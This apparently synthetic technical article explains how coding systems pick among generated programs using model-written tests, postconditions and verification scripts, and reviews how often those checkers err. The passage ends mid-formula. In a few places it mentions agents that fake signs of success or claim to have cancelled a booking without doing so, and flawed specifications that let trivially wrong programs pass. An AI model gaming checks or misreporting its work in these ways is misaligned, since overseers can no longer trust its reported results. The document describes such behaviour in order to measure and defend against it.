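# Choosing among generated programs with model-written checkers that are sometimes wrong

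## How does a model-written checker choose among candidate programs?

A language model writes a program by sampling one small piece of text after another from learned probabilities, so the same request produces different programs on different runs, some correct and some faulty. Many coding systems take advantage of this by sampling several programs for one task and keeping one. To choose a correct program, they need a way to check the candidates. Benchmarks come with tests that people wrote, but most everyday tasks don't, and good tests take a lot of work to write. So the language model often writes the tests too, and some of those tests are wrong.

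Given a task described in words, a model writes N programs, the candidates. The same model, or another one, writes a number of checkers, which are pieces of code that accept or reject a candidate. A computer runs the candidates against the checkers, and a fixed rule, the selector, uses the verdicts to choose one program to return, or none if the design allows that. The selector never has access to information about which programs and checkers are actually correct, beyond the verdicts themselves. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem, in which any program or test may be wrong and one can observe only which programs pass which tests.

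A program is correct if it does what the person who described the task wanted, but the description may not fully specify what that is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) treats the description as a lossy compression of the intended algorithm. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. A function should remove the numbers that have duplicates from a list. The programmer wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4], but a reader could just as well expect one copy of the 2 to stay, and GPT-4 wrote one check for each reading. Experiments usually count a program as correct if it passes a full set of hidden tests.

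### The forms a checker takes

Take a task simple enough to follow by eye: return the numbers in a list in ascending order. Suppose a model has written two checks of the output, in Python:

```python
def never_decreases(inp, out):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))

def always_grows(inp, out):
    return all(a < b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

The first checker accepts any output that never decreases, even an empty list, which has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. It therefore accepts a program that returns an empty list for every input. The second requires each element to be larger than the one before it. It also accepts the empty list, and it rejects some correct outputs. For the input [2, 1, 2], it rejects the right answer, [1, 2, 2], because the two 2s are equal.

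Both functions are attempts at a postcondition, a condition that a program's output must satisfy for every valid input. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, distinguish full postconditions, which accept every correct output and reject every wrong one, from partial ones, which accept every correct output but also some wrong ones. "Never decreases" is partial. A full postcondition for sorting must also require the result to preserve all the original values (*An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support*, 2012). Neither function above checks this, since neither uses its `inp` argument. "Always grows" is not even partial, because it rejects some correct outputs. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, and a few words in the description can decide whether a checker is harmless or rejects every correct program.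 Prasetya and colleagues, for instance, use a sorting function whose input contains no duplicates as their running example, and for that function "Always grows" never rejects a correct answer.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) shows a benchmark specification, written in the formal language Lean, that was meant to make a program sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification was flawed, and a model wrote a program that always returns the empty list, along with a valid proof, accepted by Lean's proof checker, that the program met the specification for all inputs. *VERINA* (2025) reports a postcondition that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for finding the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number. The postcondition overlooks the input zero, so it accepts a wrong answer and rejects a right one.

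The simplest checker is a test case, which pairs an input with its expected output. For a sorting function, the input [3, 1, 2] must return [1, 2, 3]. The model doesn't have to describe sorting in general, but it has to work out the expected output itself, and the test covers only one input. Because of these limits, Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, had models write general relations between input and output alongside test cases. Models of the time were known to be bad at predicting the output of an unfamiliar program, but they could often name constraints that the output should obey.

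A postcondition needs inputs to run on, and a property-based test supplies them. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) defines such a test as a generator that draws many inputs and an oracle that checks the property on each input and its output. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) gives an example for prime factorisation in which one script multiplies the returned factors and compares the product with the input, while a second script produces random inputs. (This check would accept [12] as the factorisation of 12.) The generator matters as much as the property. If it only draws lists without repeats, "always grows" accepts every correct sorting program, and the test never reveals that this property rejects correct output containing repeats.

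The largest checkers are whole scripts. They are used on tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools), where the result is a repaired code repository or a changed booking rather than a single return value. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the script receives the agent's tool calls, a record of its interactions, or a proposed code change with a copy of the repository, depending on the task. The model writes the script without access to any of this. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) stress that the model must write the script before any candidate exists, so they tell it exactly what evidence the script will get. For customer-service tasks, the evidence is the messages and the database before and after; for software tasks, it is the patched repository, where the script runs its own tests. When the database and the messages both bear on a requirement,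 the database takes precedence, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

Scripts of this kind are unreliable. Yin and colleagues compared 19 models, whose scripts accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions.

A judge (a model prompted to assess an answer) or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) instead reads the candidate and returns a verdict directly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this verdict reflects the judging model's biases. A checker also reflects the misreadings of the model that wrote it, but it is code that a person can read and a computer can run again. Its verdict is based on what the program does when it runs, which a judge that only reads the code has to guess. The checker's weakness is that the model writes it once for the whole batch, so a mistake in it affects every candidate that triggers it, whereas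 a judge's mistake on one candidate need not recur on the next.

### Rates, coverage and the pass matrix

Suppose a model has produced five candidates for the sorting task. Two sort correctly by different methods. One always returns an empty list, one sorts but drops duplicates, and one sorts in descending order. Each of the two postconditions runs on the inputs [3, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 2] and accepts a candidate if it holds on both. The third checker is the test case above.

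| Candidate | Correct? | Never decreases | Always grows | [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct sort | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Correct sort, other method | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Returns an empty list | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Sorts, drops duplicates | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Sorts in descending order | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros and ones form the pass matrix, with a row for each candidate and a column for each checker. The selector uses only these three columns, and the "Correct?" column is included for the reader's reference.

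Here, "positive" means that the checker accepts a program, whereas in bug-finding tools it means that the tool raises an alarm. A checker's true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. "Never decreases" accepts both correct programs and two of the three wrong ones, so its rates are 1 and 2/3. "Always grows" has rates of 0 and 2/3. Yin and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that the checker rejects. This equals one minus the false positive rate as long as the checker always returns a verdict, which it fails to do if its script crashes or times out.

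Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. "Never decreases" accepts four programs, of which two are correct, so its precision is 1/2; for "always grows" it is zero. Unlike the two rates, precision depends directly on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with. If that share is p, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With two correct candidates in five, the formula gives the 1/2 just counted. A stronger model that wrote nine correct programs in ten would lift the precision of the same flawed checker to about 93%.

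No checker can find a correct program in a batch that contains none. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. If each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 92% for p = 0.4 and five candidates. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers coverage. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an early OpenAI code model that solved 33.5% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 77.4% when any of 100 programs could count. If every problem had been equally hard, with a 33.5% chance of success per program, 100 programs would almost always have included a correct one. But the model almost never solved some of the problems, so a checker would rarely have a correct program to choose for those. Across the whole benchmark, choosing among the 100 programs can raise the share of problems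 solved by at most 43.9 percentage points, the difference between the two figures.

### From verdicts to one program

Four simple rules recur throughout the literature.

- *First accepted* returns the first candidate that passes the required checkers.
- *Random among accepted* draws one of the passing candidates by lot.
- *Most passes* returns the candidate with the most ones in its row.
- *Largest agreeing group* puts candidates that behave alike into groups, for instance those with identical rows, and returns a member of the biggest group.

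The rules disagree on the sorting batch. The first two rules both return the program that drops duplicates, because it is the only one that passes all three checkers. The most-passes rule also returns it, since each correct program passes only two. The agreement rule returns a correct program, because the largest agreeing group consists of the two correct ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues give an example with the same pattern, in which four programs for adding two numbers are run on five generated tests, two of them wrong. A faulty program passes four tests, while the correct ones pass three. The agreement rule needs enough correct candidates to form a group. It also helps that sorting has exactly one right output for each input. If a task allows several right answers, correct programs can end up in different groups.

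### The methods of 2022

Grouping by behaviour came to prominence with AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes sampling up to a million programs per problem, of which only ten could be submitted. The human-written example tests in the problem statement removed about 99% of the programs, but thousands could remain. A separately trained model then wrote further inputs, without expected outputs. The system clustered programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each cluster, starting with the largest. The reasoning was that correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways. With 100,000 samples from the larger model, clustering raised the share of test problems solved from 27.7% to 29.6%.

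*Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduces MBR-Exec, which also needs no expected outputs, from a model or any other source. It runs all candidates on a test input, usually just one, and returns the candidate whose output matches the most other candidates' outputs. On Spider, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, it reached 63.6%, compared with 48.5% for a single sampled program.

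In CodeT, the model that writes the programs also writes the test cases, including the expected outputs. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In the sorting matrix, the two correct programs score 2 × 2 = 4 and the program that drops duplicates scores 1 × 3 = 3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assumed that programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. With OpenAI's strongest code model at the time, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with one returned program from 47.0% to 65.8%.

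All three methods fix in advance how much agreement counts, whereas Li and colleagues' Speculyzer learned it from data. It sampled 100 programs per problem together with test cases and logical relations, and ran the relations on a few inputs that the model proposed. For each program it recorded the share of test cases passed, the share of relations passed, the number of programs with the same results, and the probability that the model gave the program. A logistic regression then weighted these four measures to estimate the probability that the program was correct. If every program fell below a chosen threshold, the system returned nothing. On HumanEval, a threshold strict enough that no returned program was wrong reduced the share of solvable problems solved from 93.4% to 44.4%. A looser threshold solved 90.7% of them, with nine in ten answers correct. Fitting the weights required a set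 of problems with trusted tests, which CodeT does not need.

Selection rules from 2022 are still in use. Menet and colleagues, who tested selectors on seven recent open-weight models, place AlphaCode, MBR-Exec, most passes and CodeT in a single scheme, in which each rule estimates the probability that a candidate is correct. The estimate is based on the candidate's agreement with other programs, the tests it passes or, for CodeT, the product of the two. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) runs CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 generated tests per problem on an extended HumanEval and up to 100 on the longer problems of LiveCodeBench, where generating tests takes much more compute.

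## How often are generated checkers wrong, and why?

All of these selection rules use verdicts, so their success depends on how often a generated checker's verdict is wrong. VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures this for whole scripts. A model writes each script from the same instruction and environment it would get if it had to do the agent task itself. The researchers then freeze the script and run it on hidden attempts for which the correct verdict, PASS or FAIL, is known.

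The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. The script checks function calls in 95 of them, an agent's interactions or the state they leave behind (such as a changed order) in 80, and a change to a code repository in 47. Of the 4,993 hidden attempts, 1,566 should get a PASS: one reference solution per task, 840 variants with cosmetic changes, and 504 that solve the task with a different implementation or by a different route. The other 3,427 should get a FAIL. Most of these are ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or a single wrong value, and 798 are attacks, such as attempts that fake the signs of success.

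A benchmark of this kind depends on accurate labels, so the researchers compared the label they assigned to each attempt when they built it with the verdict of the original benchmark's checking script. They settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements. They also reran the scripts to see whether the verdicts changed, matched every recorded verdict to the exact files that produced it, and looked for identical inputs with opposite labels. On every task, a script that always accepts, always rejects, or accepts only the reference solution had to misjudge at least one attempt. Finally, they made 1,410 damaged versions of the original scripts, each with one check broken, and every version changed the verdict on at least one attempt.

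The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks because their published checkers were faulty. In 35 of those, the code that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. So checkers in established benchmarks are sometimes wrong too, and agreement between two opinions does not guarantee that every remaining label is right.

### Scripts reject too much

Yin and colleagues ran their 19 models in the same harness, the software that manages a model's calls and tools. True positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%, so the scripts rejected most bad attempts but also many good ones.

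The benchmark's main score adds the two rates and subtracts 100. If a script always returns a verdict, this equals its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, a difference known as its discriminative power. A script that gives the same verdict every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra came first with 62.1, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 54.0 and Kimi K3 with 53.4. Scores changed a lot with the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent tool, the best result of all 36 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The harnesses also ran with different reasoning settings, so these differences can't be traced to any one component.

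The averages hide large differences between kinds of task:

| What the script checks | Tasks | Mean true positive rate | Mean true negative rate | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| Interactions or resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code changes | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On function calls, scripts by eight of the 19 models accepted good attempts more reliably than they rejected bad ones. On state tasks, no model's scripts accepted half of the good attempts. This may be because an agent can reach the same final state by many routes, but the three task groups also differ in their source benchmarks and mix of attempts. The models differ most on code changes, which are the closest of the three to the programs a coding system would choose among. Scripts by Kimi K3 and GPT-6-astra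 accepted nearly four fifths of the correct patches, while those by the older GPT-5.1 accepted none.

Four models had negative discriminative power on code changes, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at −25.9. A negative score normally means that a checker is misleading and passes wrong candidates more often than correct ones. Here it can also result from scripts that crash or time out, because they return no verdict and get no credit on either correct or wrong candidates. Depending on the model, missing verdicts account for between 0% and 42.9% of the good attempts that its scripts failed to accept, and explicit FAIL verdicts account for the rest.

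A checker can easily get a high true negative rate by rejecting nearly everything. On the state tasks, scripts by GPT-5.6-sol rejected every attack but accepted only 23.0% of the valid attempts.

### A third of the scripts reject everything

Whether a correct solution is accepted depends mostly on which script checks it, so GPT-6-astra's true positive rate of 67.4% doesn't mean that any given correct solution has about two chances in three of being accepted. An all-reject checker fails every attempt at its task, good or bad. In stored records for nine models, such scripts produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

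The same pattern appeared in a separate batch of scripts that GPT-6-astra wrote for all 222 tasks in two harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort. Across these four conditions, 68 to 75 of the 222 scripts were all-reject, and they caused 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections. In the common harness at low effort, 123 scripts accepted every valid attempt, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some.

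In that last condition, the true positive rate was 64.0% and the true negative rate 95.0% over all 222 tasks. The 75 all-reject scripts contribute 0% to the first average and 100% to the second. The other 147 scripts accept about 97% of valid attempts and reject about 92% of invalid ones. The model's checkers therefore look strict because a minority of them are broken, and the rest are, if anything, slightly too lenient. On the third of tasks with broken scripts, no correct candidate can pass, however many the model samples.

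In the main comparison, GPT-6-astra's scripts often rejected ordinary correct solutions, and rejected unusual ones somewhat more often. They accepted only 69% of the reference solutions, almost the same share as for the cosmetic variants, and 57% of the alternative implementations and routes. Testing a script on one ordinary correct solution would have exposed most of the problem, if the model had had such a solution and had managed to run it.

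### Requirements that the task never stated

Yin and colleagues read 16 of GPT-6-astra's failing scripts, from 12 tasks, along with records of how the model wrote them. They picked scripts whose failures they could explain, so the sample can be used to identify causes but not to estimate how common each one is. All 16 scripts contained a condition that neither the instruction nor the environment's rules impose, and these conditions led to 119 false rejections.

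One of the tasks simulates customer service at a bank. The agent must submit a credit card application for the customer and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The script has to catch agents that make unrelated changes, so it fails any attempt that uses a tool outside an allowlist. The list omits a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the task provides that tool and the lookup changes nothing. All nine valid attempts use it. The script labels the lookup an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejects all nine before replaying any of them in the simulated bank.

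The model had a chance to notice the gap in the list, because while writing a script it can test the draft on attempts it invents, some meant to pass and some meant to fail. Here the attempt meant to pass did not include the lookup, so a successful test could not have revealed the gap. The model had also used up its budget of 20 executions, which covers both exploring the environment and testing the script. The replay therefore could not run, the good attempt received a FAIL, and the model submitted the script with a note that it had not finished validating it.

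In the second case the self-tests went well. The task is to repair a fault in Django, a Python web framework, that makes certain database queries refer to the wrong model. To stop candidate patches from tampering with the tests, the script rejects any patch that touches a file named `conftest.py`, `sitecustomize.py` or `__init__.py`. The first two names are reasonable to block, but Python projects also keep ordinary source code in `__init__.py` files. All four correct patches in the benchmark edit one such file, `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, so the script rejects them without running any tests.

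Before submitting this script, the model had fixed a compatibility problem, a malformed patch and a missing reset of the environment. Its own correct patch then passed, while an incorrect patch and an empty one failed. But the correct patch edited `query.py`, so testing more correct patches to that file wouldn't have revealed the invented ban on `__init__.py`. More wrong patches wouldn't have revealed it either, since a wrong patch that breaks the ban should fail anyway. GPT-6-astra's scripts for the same task under the other three conditions had no such ban, and they accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the ban added no protection on these cases.

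Half of the 16 scripts followed the Django pattern, in which the self-tests use only solutions that the faulty condition allows. The other half followed the banking pattern, in which no correct solution passed during the model's own testing. Some of the invented requirements are very small. In a shopping task, a script counted the office items in an order by keyword. Its list had "headset" but not "headphones", so it found two office items instead of three and rejected all nine valid attempts. Outside this sample, a script by GPT-5.6-sol rejected all seven valid attempts because it required the raw text of some function calls to be valid JSON, a common data format, although the task did not. The self-tests supplied the calls only in parsed form, so they never reached that check.

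Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not solve this. Its score changed by +0.5 points in one harness and −1.3 in the other. At high effort, the model spent more executions on exploration. In the common harness, it ran out of executions on 77 of the 127 tasks that allow them, up from 4 at low effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks from one source, it ran out before writing the first version of the script. On function calls, where no execution is available, high effort in the same harness added 63 correct acceptances but also 128 false ones.

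### Checks that are too weak

The same task can lead to both kinds of error. In one VerifierBench task, an agent must change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. GPT-5.6-sol's script tried to parse the profile as structured data, failed, and rejected all 24 attempts, including six valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8's script accepted all six valid attempts but also 12 of the 18 invalid ones, because it checked the new location but didn't properly check that the other fields were unchanged. Kimi K3's script also checked the other fields and accepted only two invalid attempts.

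Research on generated postconditions has looked at such weak checks more closely. A full postcondition combines two properties. Let P(x) mean that x is a valid input for the task, let Q(x, y) mean that y is a right output for x, and let G(x, y) be the postcondition that the model wrote. The postcondition accepts every right output if

P(x) and Q(x, y) together imply G(x, y), for all x and y,

and it rejects every wrong output if

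P(x) and G(x, y) together imply Q(x, y), for all x and y.

These properties are usually called soundness and completeness, but papers differ on which is which. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) treats a violated specification as a bug alarm, so a sound specification raises no alarm on a correct program, and a complete one raises an alarm on every faulty program. *VERINA* treats the specification as a guarantee about the programs that satisfy it, so a sound specification accepts only correct programs. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses a different pair of terms.

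| Property | Richter and Wehrheim | VERINA | Zhang and Zhai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every correct program | sound | complete | correct |
| Rejects every faulty program | complete | sound | complete (if also correct) |

A reader who carries the word "sound" from one paper to another can get the result backwards, so the plain descriptions are safer.

Zhang and Zhai had five models write postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. Each method comes with its developers' tests and an average of more than 20 mutants (copies of the method with a deliberate fault). A set of postconditions is correct if the original method satisfies all of them when run on the tests. It is complete if it is correct and every mutant violates at least one of them. GPT-5 wrote a correct set 48.3% of the time and a complete one 25.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures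 were 62.9% and 20.7%, so about two thirds of its correct sets missed at least one mutant.

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a mutant survived to see what the weak sets miss. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely. They checked its type, a rough range or a special case but did not check the main computation, just as checking that a sorted list never decreases doesn't check that it contains the right numbers. In 34% of the 50 cases, the loosely constrained value was just a single number or something similar. In 16% of the 50, the postconditions instead failed to constrain a change that the method makes to an object.

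Among 50 examined sets that rejected the original method, the most common cause, at 54%, was misuse of the specification language. For example, the Java notation can refer to a value as it was before the method ran, and models applied this to variables that did not exist at that time. Another 34% demanded behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supports, the same fault as in the banking and Django scripts. Adding a short guide to the notation removed many false rejections, raising Claude's share of correct sets to 81.4%, but its share of complete sets rose only to 28.3%.

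Richter and Wehrheim found a similar gap on an extended version of HumanEval. They asked models for contracts, each made up of a postcondition and a precondition that states which inputs are valid. They then gave CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which an assertion fails, 60 seconds to find a fault in each contract using the reference program. It found none in 81.1% of GPT-5's contracts. Far fewer, 29.9%, let the tool catch every mutant. The paper describes this figure in one place as a share of all contracts and in another as a share of the sound ones. But with GPT-5's sound contracts, the tool caught 73.0% of individual mutants, so a contract that misses some faults can still catch most of them.

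The precondition matters a great deal. When Richter and Wehrheim used the earlier prompt by Endres and colleagues, which requests only a postcondition, 86.6% of GPT-5's answers held on the benchmark's test inputs, but only 13.0% held under the CrossHair search. Most of the rest failed on inputs that the task excludes. For example, one HumanEval task is to find the largest prime factor of a number that is guaranteed to be greater than 1 and not prime. A generated postcondition for this task fails on the correct program when the input is 1. A property-based test will reject correct programs in the same way if its generator produces excluded inputs, even if the property is right for every valid input.

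That postcondition is also too weak. It requires the result to divide the input and to have no smaller divisor apart from 1, but it doesn't require the largest such number. It therefore accepts 2 as the answer for 12. It even accepts a program that returns 1 for every input, since 1 divides everything and has no smaller divisors.

*VERINA* asks for Lean specifications for 189 tasks, and OpenAI's o3 wrote one that passed on both properties 52.3% of the time. The share that would mislead a selector is smaller than the remaining 47.7%, because 23.1% of o3's postconditions did not compile, which any system notices at once. The evaluation was inconclusive on whether another 14.9% accept wrong outputs. It showed that 1.8% do, and that 2.3% reject right ones. o4-mini wrote a clearly weak check for the task of adding two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. Its postcondition requires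 the right sum and valid digits but does not forbid leading zeros, so it accepts [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, where the answer should be [2, 1].

Some errors come from misreading a single word. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models to write a postcondition for a program that finds the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter. None of the models got it right in ten tries. The closest answers, from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, passed 93% of the tests but also treated "11" as a stutter, although 1 is not a letter. Prasetya and colleagues point out that a human programmer could easily miss this too.

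Their study also suggests that measured error rates are often too low, because a checker can pass every test and still be wrong on an input nobody tried. They tested the postconditions first on hand-written cases that covered every branch of the reference programs, and then on additional tool-generated cases. Of the Claude 3.7 answers that passed the first round, 32 (9.6%) failed the second.

### Why a formal proof does not help

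It is tempting to answer that formal verification would settle the matter. A proof assistant such as Lean can establish that a program f satisfies a postcondition on all valid inputs, including those nobody tried. But the theorem it establishes is

P(x) implies G(x, f(x)), for all x,

and this contains G, the condition that the model wrote, and not Q, the condition that the programmer had in mind. If G is too weak, the theorem is true for some faulty programs as well. Take a program that adds two digit lists correctly and then attaches a needless zero to the result. It satisfies o4-mini's postcondition on every input, and a valid proof of this exists. The program that always returned an empty list, in the sorting benchmark mentioned earlier, came with just such a proof.

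If G is too strong, requiring a proof can favour the wrong program. Suppose the specification for sorting combines the earlier "always grows" check with the requirement that the result contain the same distinct values as the input. No correct sorting program satisfies this for lists with repeats, but a program that drops duplicates does, so the wrong program would be the one with a proof. If the model also writes the precondition P, it can make that too strong as well. Excluding awkward inputs makes the theorem easier to prove but less useful.

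*VERINA* includes a task that asks for a program, a specification and a proof all at once. The proof must use a specification that people have checked, because otherwise a model could write one that merely restates its program. A benchmark can supply a trusted specification, but in everyday use a model usually writes the checker because no trusted specification is available.

### Wrong expected outputs in tests

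A test case can also be wrong for a simpler reason, which is that the model works out the wrong expected output. *QualityFlow* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of the tests its system generated were incorrect, though this figure applies to a narrow selection.

QualityFlow is a system in which several prompted models write, test and repair a program. It was run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 500 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. A model-based review accepted the first program for all but 81 of them. For those 81, the system generated 3,992 tests, and the first program failed 1,963. Of these failed tests, 62% were wrong, judged by whether the benchmark's reference solution passes them. This figure covers only the harder problems, and only the tests that disagreed with the program. Wrong tests are more common in that group because a correct program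 fails a test only if the test is wrong.

The same data give a rough lower limit on the share of tests that are wrong. About 1,222 of the 1,963 tests were wrong, which is 31% of all the tests written for those 81 problems. Some of the tests that the program passed may also be wrong, and the study gives no figure for the other 419 problems. On HumanEval, the share was 44%, but this comes from only 39 tests on four problems. With an older model, Claude 3 Opus, the share was 71% on MBPP.

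Wrong tests this common still do real damage when a system relies on them. QualityFlow uses failed tests to repair programs. When Hu and colleagues removed the review that lets accepted programs skip repair, only 56.8% of the MBPP programs were correct after one round of repair, compared with about 93% with the review. Wrong tests had prompted changes to many programs that were already correct.

They also tried to filter the tests by having the model work out each expected output again from the problem description. This removed 79% of the wrong tests, but the published precision and recall imply that it also removed about 84% of the right ones, so on this sample the filter did slightly worse than discarding tests at random. Claude 3 Opus, which had a larger set of failed tests, removed 90% of the wrong tests and 75% of the right ones. A model that gets an output wrong has no independent source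 for the right answer when it tries again.

### Models that read the code without running it

Hu and colleagues also tested a reviewer that only reads the programs. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether each of the 500 MBPP programs was correct and compared its answers with the benchmark's tests. The model wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct programs, far fewer than the scripts in VerifierBench did. But it also accepted 87% of the wrong ones, unlike the all-reject scripts, which accepted nothing. Its discriminative power was less than five percentage points, so its approval was almost no evidence that a program was correct.

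The reviewer did much better when it had to trace the program step by step on given test inputs and compare the result with the expected output. It still wrongly rejected about 7% of the correct programs, but it accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones. However, the expected outputs came from the tests that accompany each MBPP problem, which the benchmark also uses to decide which programs are correct. The experiment shows that a model can often predict what a short program will return. A selector without trusted tests would still have to find the right expected outputs, and the failed attempt to filter generated tests suggests that this was the harder part. On HumanEval, where only seven of the programs were wrong, the step-by-step reviewer accepted four of them.

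### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies can't be combined into a single error rate for generated checkers because their figures measure different things. Yin and colleagues count how many attempts a script judges correctly. Zhang and Zhai count how many sets of postconditions have no detected errors, so a set that catches 24 of 25 mutants is incomplete, just like one that catches none. If those mutants were the wrong candidates, the first set would have a false positive rate of 4% and the second 100%. In QualityFlow, a test is correct if its expected output is right, no matter how many faulty programs pass it. A test that sorts an already sorted list is correct by this measure, but it accepts a program that returns its input unchanged.

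The wrong programs also differ, and a false positive rate depends on which ones are used to measure it. Mutants contain small faults that a tool or a model has inserted into working code. The attacks in VerifierBench are attempts to fool a script. A selector mostly has to reject programs that a model wrote as real attempts at the task but got wrong, perhaps through the same misreading that made the checker wrong.

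The studies also differ in what the model was given when it wrote the checker. In two of Zhang and Zhai's three settings, the model had the code of a working method, which a selector lacks. The gap between correct and complete sets was widest in the third setting, where the model had only a description. They also treat missing verdicts differently. VerifierBench scores a crash as a failure on both sides, while *VERINA* separately reports specifications that don't compile. The models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6-astra, two years apart.

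The error rate of one model's checkers can vary widely by task, even within a single study. In VerifierBench's common harness, GPT-6-astra's scripts accepted 92.8% of valid attempts at function calls, 78.3% of correct code changes and 31.0% of valid attempts on state tasks. The overall average was 67.4%, which differs from each of these rates by more than 10 percentage points.

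## What does one noisy checker do as more candidates are sampled?

A checker can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one, and the number of candidates determines which mistake matters more. If the checker wrongly rejects the only candidate, the system has nothing to return, but among a hundred candidates there is usually another correct one. More candidates don't make up for wrong acceptances in the same way, because they also include more wrong programs that the checker could accept. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for this trade-off.

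### The success formula

For one task and one fixed checker, let p be the probability that a sampled candidate is correct, t the checker's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The selector draws N candidates and returns one at random from those the checker accepts. If the checker accepts none, the selector returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

The checker accepts a correct candidate with probability a = tp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). It therefore accepts any given candidate with probability

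s = a + f(1 − p).

Picking at random among the accepted candidates succeeds exactly as often as picking the first accepted one, because the order in which candidates arrive is itself random. The first accepted candidate is at position k, and is correct, if the checker rejects the k − 1 candidates before it and then accepts a correct one. This has probability a(1 − s)^(k−1). Adding up over all N positions gives

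success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the checker's precision. As N grows, the probability of accepting something approaches 1, so the success rate rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling, but never exceeds it. More sampling can't raise this ceiling, because an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s regardless of when it was sampled. For the same reason, a system can stop at the first acceptance. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, doing so saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

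The formula assumes that the candidates are independent once the task and the checker are fixed, so knowing whether one candidate is correct or accepted does not help predict whether the next one will be. A checker that always returns the same verdict on the same program can satisfy this, because f is the chance that a newly sampled wrong program is one that it accepts. Showing the model its earlier attempts would break the assumption. Iyengar does not model this kind of dependence and warns that it may bias the results, especially at large N.

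### A lenient checker and a strict one

Suppose one candidate in five is correct (p = 0.2). A lenient checker accepts 70% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. A strict checker accepts 30% of the correct candidates and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Candidates sampled | Lenient (t = 0.7, f = 0.1) | Strict (t = 0.3, f = 0.01) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
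| 18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The lenient checker is better for small batches, and the strict one overtakes it at about 18 candidates. On average, the lenient checker needs between four and five candidates before it accepts one, and the strict checker needs about 15. By 18 candidates the lenient checker has almost reached its ceiling of 0.64, while the strict one is still well below its ceiling of 0.88.

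Dividing the top and bottom of a/s by tp shows what sets the ceiling:

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)).

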